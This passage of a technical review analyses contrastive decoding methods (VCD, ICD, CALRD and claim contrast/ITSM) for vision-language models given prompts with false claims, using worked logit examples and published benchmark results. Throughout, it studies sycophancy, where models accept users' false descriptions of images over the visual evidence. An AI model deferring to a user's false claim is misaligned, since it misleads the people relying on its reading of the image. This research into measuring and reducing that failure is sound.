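| VCD with a Yes shift of 3 | +2.4 (Yes, wrong) | +3.6 (Yes, right) |

The same push towards "Yes" could make VCD look like good protection against users who mislead the model if a test contained only false denials, and look harmful if the test contained only false claims of presence.

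If noise also makes the model rely more on the claim, the subtraction pushes the answer away from what the user said. This works against the Yes shift when the user falsely says something is present, and adds to it when the user falsely says something is absent.

A Yes shift can also make the model wrong when the user is right. Suppose a picture of a cluttered garden contains no dog but gives only weak evidence of the dog's absence (V = −0.5), the prior is 0.5, and the user correctly says that there is no dog (C = −1.5). The main pass gives −1.5, a correct "No". VCD alone would strengthen this to −1.9, but a Yes shift of 3 changes it to +1.1, and the model wrongly answers "Yes". A method that corrects many false denials may therefore just be contradicting users who say that something is absent, whether they are right or wrong.

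InstructBLIP's contrast pass leans towards "Yes", so subtracting it should instead shift answers towards "No" and make false claims of presence easier to correct than false claims of absence.

### Only the prefix differs in ICD

ICD keeps the real image in both passes, as well as the claim. Let D be the amount by which the role prefix changes the margin, so that the contrast pass gives V + P + C + D. The form of ICD with the extra weight on the main pass then gives

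(V + P + C) − αD

and the formula published by Wang and colleagues gives

(1 − λ)(V + P + C) − λD

In the weighted form, the image, the prior and the claim all keep their original weights. With α = 1, ICD can overturn the wrong "Yes" about the dog only if the prefix pushes the contrast pass towards "Yes" by more than the whole main margin of 1.0. In the published formula with λ = 1, the main margin disappears and only the effect of the prefix is left:

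| Effect of the prefix (D) | Contrast pass | Weighted form (α = 1) | Published formula (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 (Yes) | +0.4 (Yes) |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 (Yes) | 0 (tie) |
| +0.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 (Yes) | −0.4 (No) |
| +1.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 (No) | −1.5 (No) |

The prefix's effect may be far too small for the weighted form to help. On the wrong "Yes" answers that Bendre and colleagues examined, the prefix moved the margin towards "Yes" by an average of only 0.17. A change of that size would lower the dog margin from 1.0 to 0.83. The published formula would answer "No", but only 54% of the time under sampling.

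In theory, the published formula with λ = 1 can remove the claim. If the prefix weakens the image evidence by a fifth and changes nothing else, D is 0.4 and the result is −0.4, exactly a fifth of the image evidence. Neither the prior nor the claim affects it. But this also removes true claims and most of the image evidence. If the prefix has any other effect, such as a general lean towards "Yes", that effect could decide the answer instead of the remaining image evidence.

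The additive model fits InstructBLIP less well because a claim that reaches its Q-Former can affect the image vectors, so V and C are no longer separate. In the version of the code from PostMindLab that gives the Q-Former only the prefix, the contrast pass lacks this effect, so the subtraction could amplify the claim's effect on the image vectors instead of reducing it.

### The filter's ten-to-one limit

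The plausibility filter uses the probabilities from the main pass, which the claim has already influenced. With β = 0.1, the filter removes "No" and makes a wrong "Yes" final once the claim pushes the probability of "Yes" above about 91% (odds of ten to one, or a margin of about 2.3). In the original dog example, "No" is 37% as probable as "Yes", so it passes the filter and VCD can choose it.

Suppose that both the image evidence and the claim are stronger, with V = −4 and C = 6. The main margin is +2.5, so "No" is only 8% as probable as "Yes". The subtraction would give a margin of −0.7 and correct the answer, but the filter has already removed "No". Increasing α can't bring it back, because the filter doesn't use the contrast pass.

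Models often exceed this limit even without a claim. The median margin of 3.16 in the experiment by Bendre and colleagues corresponds to odds of about 24 to 1, so the default filter would make at least half of LLaVA-1.5's "Yes" answers final. Most of those answers were correct, so this usually helps. But a persuasive false claim can push a wrong answer past the same limit, and the filter then makes that answer final too.

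A looser filter leaves more room for correction but also keeps more implausible tokens. Setting β = 0.01 raises the limit to 100 to 1. Setting β = 0.5 lowers it to 2 to 1, and the filter would then discard "No" even in the original dog example. In the original VCD tests, β = 0.5 gave LLaVA-1.5 its best score on the hallucination subtasks of MME, so a setting chosen on neutral questions could work poorly on misleading prompts.

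### Questions that presuppose the claim

When a user asks "Why are there five ducks in the image?" about a picture of six, a direct answer is likely to start with a word like "The" or "Because". A correction might start with "Actually", which can be unlikely even if the model has some evidence that the number is wrong.

The filter can block the correction, as an example with invented logits shows. Suppose "The" has a logit of 4.0 in the main pass and 4.2 in the contrast pass. "Actually" has 1.5 in the main pass but −1.5 in the contrast pass, where the ducks are too unclear to give the model much evidence against the claim. With α = 1, the combined scores are 3.8 for "The" and 4.5 for "Actually", so the subtraction favours the correction. But "Actually" is only 8% as probable as "The" in the main pass, so the filter discards it.

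The answer could instead start with words that fit either reply, such as "There are", which can lead to "six ducks, not five" or to "five ducks because". The image is directly relevant when the model chooses the number, so VCD has another chance to help. But if the model writes "five", that word becomes part of the partial answer in both passes. For every later token, both the user's prompt and the model's own text then support the false claim, and the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of either.

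In *PVFH-Bench*, reasoning before answering made models accept more false premises. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for this, suggesting that models can carry the premise through their reasoning and treat weak visual cues as evidence for it.

A model's training also affects how likely it is to start with a correction. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) argues that a model learns to accept premises if every training question asks about an object that is in the image. When a question presupposed oranges but the picture showed a bowl of strawberries, models trained on questions with true premises described the oranges. A model trained to describe images, without questions about particular objects, identified the strawberries and rejected the question. All of these models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, but the evidence is a set of selected examples, so it doesn't show how large the difference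 usually is. If the argument is right, training only on questions with true premises could leave contrastive decoding with few corrections to choose from, because the subtraction can only rerank openings that pass the filter.

An older approach checks the premise before the model starts to answer. *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) describes a detector for questions that don't fit the image, so that a system can decline to answer them. It also suggests telling the user which premise is false. If the user asks what the woman is wearing and the picture shows a cat, the system could reply "There is no woman." With a separate check, the correction doesn't have to be more probable than the opening words of a direct answer.

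## Tests of contrastive decoding on prompts with false claims

Few published experiments have run VCD on prompts that contradict the image. In the most direct test, *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li and colleagues gave five models false descriptions of photographs. They tested VCD but not ICD or an image-free contrast. The nearest evidence on an image-free contrast comes from BUZZY's multiple-choice questions, where the misleading text is only an answer option and is never stated as true. Zhao and colleagues used leading prompts to test a different method, which subtracts the user's claim.

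### False descriptions before a question

Li and colleagues built Conflict-VQA, a dataset of 5,969 questions about photographs. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two short passages. The matching passage describes the picture accurately, and the conflicting passage is nearly identical but changes one statement. For example, one photograph shows a grey-haired man in a black shirt, but the conflicting passage describes his hair as blonde. The model reads one of the passages and then must give his hair colour.

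They ran VCD only with top-p sampling (p = 0.9). The table gives accuracy in percent and includes greedy decoding for comparison:

| Model | Matching passage, greedy | Conflicting passage, greedy | Conflicting passage, sampling | Conflicting passage, VCD with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.7 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 23.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 42.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 46.4 |
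| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 75.5 |

VCD raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over sampling for four of the models, but it improved on greedy decoding only for the two LLaVA models. Both Qwen models scored slightly lower with VCD than with greedy decoding, so the plausibility filter alone could explain their gains over sampling.

The filter doesn't explain the LLaVA gains well. It makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, but greedy decoding scored lower than sampling for LLaVA-1.5 and only half a point higher for LLaVA-1.6. So the subtraction itself probably helped these two models.

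VCD didn't necessarily make the models more resistant to false claims. The false passage lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so most of the model's errors had some other cause. LLaVA-1.5 did better with VCD and a false passage than with greedy decoding and a true passage, so VCD must have corrected some answers that the model got wrong even when the passage contained the right answer. The model scored 38.7% with a true passage, and it may have lost many points because of how it phrases its answers.

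The LLaVA-1.6 results are better evidence. Under greedy decoding, the conflicting passage lowered the model's score by 12.5 points. With VCD, the score with that passage was 4.0 points higher, about a third of the loss. But Li and colleagues give no VCD results with matching passages, so the gain could be a general improvement, or VCD could have made the model rely less on true descriptions too.

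A Yes shift is unlikely to explain the LLaVA results. Questions about colours, attributes and numbers have no "Yes" option. For questions about presence, GPT-4o's passage, as instructed, always described an absent object as present, so the right answer was "No" and a Yes shift would have lowered the score.

In the same experiment, VCD did almost nothing to reduce object hallucination, the problem it was designed to solve. It changed F1 on POPE by at most 0.2 points compared with sampling, and for four of the five models it increased the share of captions with an invented object.

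### Yes-or-no questions with a false passage

Li and colleagues also tested VCD on an existing dataset, *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). *PhD* pairs questions about the same photograph, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". If a black motorcycle is in front of a red bus, the questions ask whether the motorcycle is black and whether it is red. Liu, Fu and colleagues chose "red" by ranking the possible wrong colours with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In the dataset's incorrect-context mode, a passage that contradicts the picture comes before the question.

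This mode has 16,844 pairs, and the dataset's totals imply one incorrect passage per pair. A model that always answered according to the passage would get both questions wrong and score 0%, while one that always answered "Yes" would score 50%.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | VCD with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 41.1 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.7 | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.7 |
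| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 |

VCD beat sampling with all five models and beat greedy decoding with four, which looks more consistent than the Conflict-VQA results. But three of the models still scored below the 50% they would have got by always answering "Yes", so a shift towards answering "Yes" could have raised their accuracy without making them less likely to accept a false claim.

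Liu and colleagues' own results suggest that this is a serious problem for LLaVA-1.5. They used the PhD Index, the harmonic mean of the shares of "Yes" questions and "No" questions that a model answers correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.443 without a passage and 0.011 with an incorrect one, so it got about 1% or less of one kind of question right. These were almost certainly the "No" questions, because the open models answered "Yes" to an average of 69% of all the dataset's questions.

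If LLaVA-1.5 behaved the same way in Li and colleagues' experiment, where its greedy accuracy was 27.7%, it got about 55% of the "Yes" questions right and almost none of the "No" questions. Answering "Yes" more often would then have lost it almost no correct answers. To gain 4.2 points over greedy decoding, the model would have to answer about 8 more of every 100 "Yes" questions correctly, which is close to the effect Yin and colleagues measured on neutral POPE questions.

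This comparison isn't exact, because Liu and colleagues also told the models to follow the image if it conflicted with the passage. Still, the comparison shows that VCD's gain for LLaVA-1.5 could come entirely from a change in how often the model answers "Yes" or "No". Separate accuracies for "Yes" and "No" questions would test this. The dataset has no mode with true passages, so it can't show whether a method also makes models ignore accurate text.

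### When later layers replace the image's answer

Li and colleagues' method, CALRD (Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding), did better than VCD on both datasets. They had found that models such as LLaVA-1.6 can switch in their late layers from the answer supported by the image to the one supported by the text, which they call late-layer textual override. CALRD is meant to undo this switch. They detected it by applying the model's output layer to the activations of each earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

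In one example, LLaVA-1.6 received a picture of a yellow banana and a passage that called it brown. "Yellow" was the top answer by layers 19 to 21, but "brown" then overtook it and "yellow" fell to about tenth place. VCD's filter would probably discard an answer ranked that low, no matter how much the subtraction favoured it.

A late change isn't always harmful. When the models answered correctly despite a conflicting passage, 89% of the changes were towards the image's answer. CALRD therefore tries to reverse only the changes in which a confident answer disappears:

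1. It finds the layer at which the predictions change most sharply, after they have begun to settle, and takes the top answer there.
2. It measures how probable that answer is at that layer (its confidence) and what fraction of this probability remains in the final layer (its retention, capped at 1).
3. It computes a correction weight, λ = confidence × (1 − retention).
4. It mixes the two sets of logits, giving weight λ to the earlier layer and 1 − λ to the final one.

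Suppose "yellow" has a probability of 80% at the earlier layer and 8% at the final layer. Its retention is 0.1, so λ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the earlier layer counts for 72% of the mixture. If "yellow" had stayed at 80%, λ would be zero and the answer would not change.

With greedy decoding, CALRD raised accuracy by 1.8 to 7.2 points on Conflict-VQA and by 3.4 to 8.6 points on the PhD questions. With sampling, it beat VCD by 1.0 to 8.6 points for every model on both datasets. It also raised F1 on neutral POPE questions by 1.5 to 5.4 points with greedy decoding, so some of its benefit is not specific to false claims.

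Li and colleagues also tested DoLa, a contrastive method that subtracts an earlier layer's scores from the last layer's. If earlier layers favor the answer the image supports, subtracting their scores should lower accuracy. InstructBLIP's accuracy on Conflict-VQA did fall, from 39.6% to 32.7%, but LLaVA-1.5's rose from 36.2% to 40.1%. The errors on these questions therefore don't all come from later layers overriding the answer the image supports.

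CALRD could also reverse a useful change. If the picture is unclear, the later layers may replace a confident visual error with the user's correct answer. CALRD doesn't detect why an earlier answer disappeared, so it could restore the error. Li and colleagues found that 91% of predictions with matching passages moved towards the image's answer or held steady, but they studied only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five trials with those passages. They tested CALRD on neutral questions and captions, not on questions with true passages.

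### Declining to answer

A model should sometimes decline to answer a question, for example when the picture doesn't contain the necessary information. *Lost in Contrast* describes tests of whether nine models do this. The questions contained no false claims, but declining a question and rejecting a false premise both require a reply that the question's wording makes unlikely.

In one test, nine models had to identify dishes in 2,424 photographs. Declining to answer counted as correct if the model did not rank the right dish first and also failed to identify it in ten separate attempts. With ordinary VCD, the models declined in only 3 of 21,816 responses.

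The plausibility filter was one cause. In the 875 cases examined with an ordinary prompt, the first token of a refusal never passed the filter. When the prompt explicitly allowed the model to decline, about a third of these tokens passed. This supports the additive model's prediction that the filter can block corrections before the subtraction affects the choice.

The other cause was the subtraction of the contrast pass. If both passes contain the instruction that allows refusals, the model usually responds to it more strongly when the image is noised. Suppose the instruction raises the score of declining, relative to answering, by 2 in the main pass and by 3 in the contrast pass. With α = 1, VCD reduces the increase to 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.

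Barua and colleagues found little sign that degrading the image strengthens the effect of a background passage, but the refusal tests suggest that it strengthens the effect of instructions about uncertainty. VCD could therefore weaken a warning such as "Check whether the object is really there" without weakening the user's false claim.

Leaving the instruction out of the contrast pass had the opposite problem. With α = 1, this doubles the instruction's effect, and a version of LLaVA declined about three quarters of the dish questions, often when it could have answered. The solution in *Lost in Contrast* uses three passes:

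score = logit(real image, with instruction) + α · [logit(real image, no instruction) − logit(noised image, no instruction)]

The instruction now counts exactly once, and α changes only the weight of the image. On 512 questions that blind users asked about their own photographs, this method scored 7.4 points higher on average than the best of the other methods for each model. A version that removed the image instead of adding noise was 8.4 points ahead. Models earned credit for correct answers and for declining unanswerable questions, so they couldn't do well by declining everything.

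A false claim in the user's question would be present in all three passes, so it would keep its original weight, as in VCD.

### False premises inside the question

Conflict-VQA and the PhD questions put the false statement in a separate passage. Other datasets have questions that presuppose it.

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) has 3,002 questions with false premises, 304 of them for testing. The models answer in their own words, and another language model compares each reply with a reference answer, so a shift toward answering Yes can't raise the score as it can on POPE. HaloQuest also has questions about fine visual details and questions that the image doesn't give enough information to answer. If a method only made a model reject more premises, the model's score on the visual-detail questions should fall.

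In the original tests, which covered all three kinds of question, human judges rated no open model above 36% accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 76%, though on a subset without pictures of people. Wang and colleagues reduced the errors by training models on HaloQuest, not by changing how the models choose words.

In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated false premises into those about objects, attributes and relationships. They took ordinary questions about photographs and had a language model replace a detail with one that contradicts the picture. A question might ask for the colour of a ball when the photograph shows only a surfing dog, or refer to a cat on a table when the cat is on the floor. The resulting dataset, MMMC, has 20,000 questions, 2,000 of them for testing.

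With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted false information in 84% of its replies, Qwen2-VL-7B in 48% and GPT-4o itself in 57%. The models did best on false objects and worst on false relationships. The tests of VCD on POPE cover only the presence of objects, so they provide little evidence of how VCD handles false relationships.

Zhang and colleagues tested prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not contrastive decoding. Their prompting results are still a useful comparison, because prompting needs no second pass. They asked the model to check, before answering, whether the image contained the information mentioned in the question. This lowered the error rate of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 67% to 50% but raised that of the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B from 41% to 60%. Reinforcement learning lowered the error rate of LLaVA-1.5 from 84% to 30%.

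Every question in MMMC contains a conflict, so a model that rejected every premise would get an error rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained models on other benchmarks to check for damage from training. LLaVA-1.5's results changed little, but InstructBLIP's score on one benchmark fell by about half after fine-tuning. A test of VCD on MMMC would need a similar check, preferably with the original versions of the same questions, whose premises are true.

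Models don't always favour the text over the image, so the choice of test questions matters. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) gave five models mismatched images and text about mathematics, science and spatial relationships. When asked to find a polynomial's roots, the models mostly followed the written formula for the simplest polynomials but relied more on the graph as the degree increased. VCD should therefore help most on questions where the model would otherwise follow the text, and show little benefit where it already follows the image.

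### False statements earlier in a conversation

A false claim can also come from the model's own previous reply. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on invented conversations in which the model appears to have misdescribed the picture and the user then asks about the wrong detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71% of these questions correctly when they were asked alone, but only 15% after the false description. GPT-4V's accuracy fell less, from 60% to 52%.

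Zhong and colleagues reduced these errors with residual visual decoding, which revises the prediction made from the full conversation using a second prediction that emphasizes the image and the user's current question. They report that the method removed more than 24% of the errors caused by the false description. Unlike VCD's contrast pass, the second prediction is meant to reduce the influence of the misleading text.

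*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem to 4,992 six-turn conversations. A misleading premise appeared in the third turn, and accuracy fell sharply from there to the fifth. It recovered considerably in the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The model therefore still had access to the visual information while it was following the false text.

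Jiang and colleagues name VCD among the methods that work on single questions but become less effective as false statements accumulate. They argue that such methods cannot easily override the bias from the conversation's text. This fits the additive model's prediction that VCD leaves the influence of such text unchanged.

### Conflicts between image, sound and text

The contrastive method in *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems relevant because it reduced one model's reliance on images and shifted some of that reliance to text. *Tri-PvP* tested models that accept images, sound and text. In each of its 8,000 examples, the three inputs support different answers. The image might show a cat while the recording contains a dog's bark and the text names a third animal. In half of the examples, the image is a written statement, such as "A cat is involved here", on a white background.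 The sound can also be a spoken statement instead of a noise such as a bark.

They ran the contrastive method on Gemma 4 E4B with α = 0.5:

score = (1 + α) · logit(sound and question) − α · logit(image, sound, text and question)

This is nearly the reverse of VCD, because it adds weight to a pass with no image and subtracts the pass with the complete input. In the additive model, the sound keeps its normal weight, while the image and the text each get a weight of −0.5.

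The share of answers that followed only the image fell in every condition. When both the image and the sound were statements, it fell from 74.9% to 38.8%. In that condition, the share of answers that pointed out the conflict or reported all three inputs without choosing one rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. Accuracy on a general benchmark with images, sound and text changed little, from 38.4% to 37.4%.

These results don't show fewer false acceptances, because no input was more reliable than the others and no answer counted as correct. Piao and colleagues treated pointing out the conflict as the best response, and the method produced more such replies. But when a user misdescribes a photograph, the model needs to rely on the image, and this method makes it rely on the image less. Piao and colleagues also did not test examples in which the text agreed with the image, so they did not measure the method's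 effect on true claims.

The share of answers that followed only the text rose by 2.2 to 13.5 points, even though the method subtracts the text as well as the image. This may be due to the plausibility filter, which keeps only tokens that are reasonably probable with the complete input, where answers based on the sound were usually rare. Once the subtraction has lowered the answer based on the image, the one based on the text may be the most probable one left. VCD uses the same filter, so if its subtraction lowers one wrong answer, another answer suggested by the prompt could still replace it.

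## Subtracting the false claim itself

VCD and ICD leave the user's claim in place because both of their passes contain it. Acting on the claim directly requires a pass without it. In *Towards Analyzing and Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) create this pass by having a language model rewrite the prompt neutrally. They then subtract the scores for the user's own wording from the scores for the rewritten prompt, a form of contrastive decoding called claim contrast here. They first called the method leading query contrastive decoding (LQCD). In a 2025 revision, retitled *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, they added several adaptive steps and renamed the method inference-time sycophancy mitigation (ITSM).

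### How claim contrast chooses a word

Suppose a picture contains a dog and the user writes, "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." The method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt as "Is there a dog in the image?"
2. The neutral pass runs the vision-language model on the picture and the rewritten prompt.
3. The contrast pass runs it on the same picture and the user's leading prompt.
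4. For every token, the method computes (1 + α) · logit(neutral) − α · logit(leading).
5. The method applies the plausibility filter and softmax, as in VCD.

In the additive model, the neutral pass has a margin of V + P (image evidence plus language prior), and the contrast pass has V + P + C, where C is the effect of the claim. The subtraction gives

(1 + α)(V + P) − α(V + P + C) = V + P − αC

The rewording already removes the claim before the subtraction starts. The subtraction then also penalizes the answer that the claim suggests, and the penalty grows with how strongly the user's words favour that answer.

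In the 2024 version, α was 0.1 for every model and question, so the claim had a tenth of its original weight, in the opposite direction. ITSM instead raises α when the two passes disagree. It measures the disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no outcome in common. If the user's prompt was already neutral, the two passes should nearly agree and the subtraction should change little. The revision gives no values for the base strength or for how quickly α grows, so it's unclear how strong the subtraction was in the new experiments.

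### The adaptive filter and the sentiment scaler

ITSM also adapts the plausibility filter:

β = β₀ + μ · (1 − entropy / log |V|)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across them. The filter is strictest when the model gives one token all the probability and loosest when all tokens are equally likely.

On yes-or-no questions, this formula makes the filter almost equally strict whether the model puts all its probability on one answer or splits it evenly between "Yes" and "No". An even split has an entropy of log 2, which is only 6% of the maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so β falls only from β₀ + μ to β₀ + 0.94μ.

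The formula also doesn't specify which prompt the filter's probabilities come from. If they come from the leading prompt, a persuasive claim could make the filter discard the right answer before the subtraction can help, as can happen with VCD. Using the neutral prompt would avoid this.

The last addition, the sentiment scaler, responds to emotional or assertive wording. Zhao and colleagues had found that more intense prompts misled three of their five models more often. A separate classifier gives the leading prompt an intensity score s between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts each token's probability:

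p_final(y) = p(y) · (1 − γs) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As printed, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every token's probability by the same factor and then divides that factor out. If "Yes" has 80% and "No" 20%, and the factor is 0.6, the products are 48% and 12%. Dividing by their sum, 60%, gives 80% and 20% again. To make the model less confident, as Zhao and colleagues intended, the scaler would have to shrink the gaps between logits, as a higher temperature does. Their code may differ from the formula.

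### Leading versions of five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to add false claims to five existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | What it tests | How the false claim enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 9,000 | presence of objects | a sentence after a yes-or-no question |
| AMBER | about 14,000 | attributes and relations | a sentence after a yes-or-no question |
| RealworldQA | 765 | everyday scenes, mostly spatial | a suggested wrong option |
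| ScienceQA | 2,017 | scientific knowledge and reasoning | a suggested wrong option |
| MM-Vet | 218 | several skills, with open answers | a "why" question that presupposes a wrong answer |

In one RealworldQA prompt, for example, the user asks how many pedestrians there are and adds, "It looks like there are 5."

Every added claim is false, which favours methods that contradict the user. On the yes-or-no questions, a program that ignored the picture and always gave the opposite of the user's answer would score 100%. Claim contrast moves closer to this behaviour as α increases, because subtracting αC favours the right answer whenever C points to the wrong one. A score above the neutral baseline is therefore not evidence that the method improves the model's use of the image.

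Besides making models agree with the user, the leading prompts pushed some models toward one answer. If a model only followed the false claims, roughly half of its changed answers would go from "Yes" to "No", since POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects. On the adversarial set, the share was 98% for Qwen-VL, 46% for LLaVA-NeXT and 9% for mPLUG-Owl2.1.

Qwen-VL's published accuracy and F1 imply the following shares of objects affirmed, in percent:

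| Prompt and method | Random: present | Random: absent | Adversarial: present | Adversarial: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84 | 5 | 84 | 20 |
| Leading | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Leading with ITSM | 78 | 1 | 77 | 6 |

Qwen-VL said an absent object was present less often when the user wrongly claimed it was there than when the user gave no opinion. It seems to have answered "No" to almost any question with an opinion attached. This is a serious failure, but the model isn't agreeing with the user, and removing the opinion from the prompt would be enough to avoid it.

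### The main results

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent on the random POPE questions and on RealworldQA:

| Model | POPE: neutral | POPE: leading | POPE: ITSM | RealworldQA: neutral | RealworldQA: leading | RealworldQA: ITSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 89.8 | 52.3 | 88.1 | 52.12 | 10.72 | 51.76 |
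| CogVLM2 | 90.4 | 66.7 | 90.6 | 63.66 | 9.15 | 47.71 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 82.8 | 63.7 | 82.9 | 59.08 | 40.78 | 50.65 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.5 | 80.2 | 91.9 | 56.86 | 42.22 | 54.51 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 87.6 | 55.6 | 87.6 | 55.69 | 32.16 | 42.75 |

On POPE, ITSM brought every model back to within two points of its neutral accuracy or slightly above it. ITSM was less effective on RealworldQA. The suggested wrong option lowered CogVLM2's accuracy by 54.5 points, and ITSM recovered 38.6 of them. It recovered less than half of mPLUG-Owl2.1's loss. One possible reason is that the rewriting sometimes left traces of the suggested option in the prompt, but the published experiments don't test this.

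On ScienceQA, the four models tested with ITSM recovered almost fully, finishing between 4.8 points below and 3.3 points above their neutral accuracy, though the false suggestions had not lowered CogVLM2's score in the first place. On AMBER's questions about attributes, ITSM raised Qwen-VL from 60.5% to 77.2%, just above its neutral 76.0%. It lowered mPLUG-Owl2.1 from 78.7% to 75.0%, but that model's neutral and leading results are identical in both accuracy and F1, which suggests a copying error.

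The methods that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison did much worse. On the random POPE questions, Qwen-VL scored 53.0% when asked to reason step by step, 50.2% with a more detailed prompt, and 44.9% with Volcano, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer. All three leave the user's claim in the prompt, so the comparison shows that removing the claim works better than asking the model to be careful, but gives little evidence about the effect of the subtraction. Zhao and colleagues did not run VCD or ICD on the leading prompts.

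### How much comes from the rewording

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to measure their contribution, separates the effect of the rewording from that of the rest of the method. On the adversarial POPE questions, the F1 score was 10.6 with the leading prompt, 77.4 with the rewording alone and 84.3 with the full method. The rewording therefore accounts for 66.8 of the 73.7 points gained, or about nine tenths. The three scores match Qwen-VL's in the main results.

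The other 6.9 points may not come from the subtraction, because the full method also includes the plausibility filter. The experiments used sampling, and the filter alone can improve sampled answers, as Bendre and colleagues found with captions. The study includes neither a greedy baseline nor a run with the rewording and the filter but no subtraction, either of which would separate the two effects.

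Part of the gain comes from the model answering "Yes" less often. On the adversarial questions, ITSM beat Qwen-VL's neutral accuracy by 3.4 points, 85.6% against 82.2%. The implied Yes rate fell from about 52% to 42%, which helps when the model is prone to affirming absent objects. On the random questions, where the model rarely affirmed absent objects anyway, a similar shift left ITSM 1.7 points below the neutral baseline. The subtraction probably didn't cause this shift, because Qwen-VL's contrast pass leans heavily towards "No" and subtracting it should have produced more "Yes" answers.

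The results on MME also suggest that something other than the subtraction improved the scores:

| Prompt | Ordinary decoding | ITSM |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63% | 80% |
| Leading | 16% | 82% |

ITSM should have had little effect on neutral prompts, as Zhao and colleagues expected, but it raised accuracy on them by 17 points. On questions about colour, accuracy rose from 20% to 78%. Guessing would get half of MME's yes-or-no questions right, so an accuracy of 20% probably means that many of the baseline answers were unusable. Rewording the questions may have led the model to answer in the expected form. Whatever the cause, the 66-point recovery on leading prompts includes a large improvement unrelated to false claims.

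The adaptive steps contributed little. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the automatic rewrites with the original neutral questions to measure how much accuracy the rewriting loses. The ITSM accuracies they list there are those of the 2024 method, so the two versions can be compared on adversarial POPE. The newer version did 0.8 points better for InternVL-1.5, 0.5 better for Qwen-VL and 1.4 worse for mPLUG-Owl2.1, with no change for the other two models. Both versions average 83.3%. The original questions scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than the automatic rewrites for four models and 4.9 points higher for InternVL-1.5, so better rewriting would help at least one model more than the adaptive steps did.

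### When the user is right

The same subtraction can make a model reject a true claim. Suppose a picture contains a dog and the user correctly says so. The image evidence is 1, the prior is 0.5, and the claim has an effect of 2.5. Without the claim, the margin is 1.5 and the model answers "Yes". Claim contrast with α = 1 gives 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.0, so the model answers "No", although it would have answered correctly with either the user's prompt or the neutral one.

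A related text-only method makes it easier to see what a weaker correction would do. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) describes a decoding method that subtracts a fraction γ of the difference between the scores with and without some biasing context. With γ = 1, this gives the scores without the context, which is the same as rewording alone. With γ = 1 + α, it gives the formula for claim contrast. With γ below 1, the claim keeps part of its influence. The table applies these settings to the true claim and to the earlier example of a garden without a dog, where the image evidence is −2 and the user falsely says there is one:

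| Method | Weight of the claim | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | +1.0 (Yes, wrong) | +4.0 (Yes, right) |
| Half of the claim removed (γ = 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.25 (No, right) | +2.75 (Yes, right) |
| Rewording alone | 0 | −1.5 (No, right) | +1.5 (Yes, right) |
| Claim contrast, α = 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.75 (No, right) | +1.25 (Yes, right) |
| Claim contrast, α = 1 | −1 | −4.0 (No, right) | −1.0 (No, wrong) |

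In both examples, the rewording already gives the right answer, so a strong subtraction can only do harm. Subtraction helps when the neutral answer and the user's claim are wrong in the same direction, but it does harm when the neutral answer is right, the user agrees with it, and the claim's effect is large.

Zhao and colleagues tested correct hints on four models and found only minor drops, with slight gains in some settings. This is consistent with the example because, with α = 0.1, the subtraction reverses a correct neutral answer only if the claim's effect is more than ten times the neutral margin. ITSM's adaptive α also gives true claims some protection. A true claim often supports the answer the model would have given anyway, so the two passes agree more closely. In the examples, the divergence is 0.06 for the true claim and 0.23 for the false one, so α would grow less for the true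 claim.

This protection fails when the model can't answer correctly without the user's hint. Suppose a dog is hidden behind a bush, the model detects as little sign of it as in the garden without a dog, and the user correctly says it's there. The scores are then the same as for the false claim, −1.5 in the neutral pass and +1.0 in the leading one. The method uses only these scores, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It raises α by the same amount and answers "No" in both.

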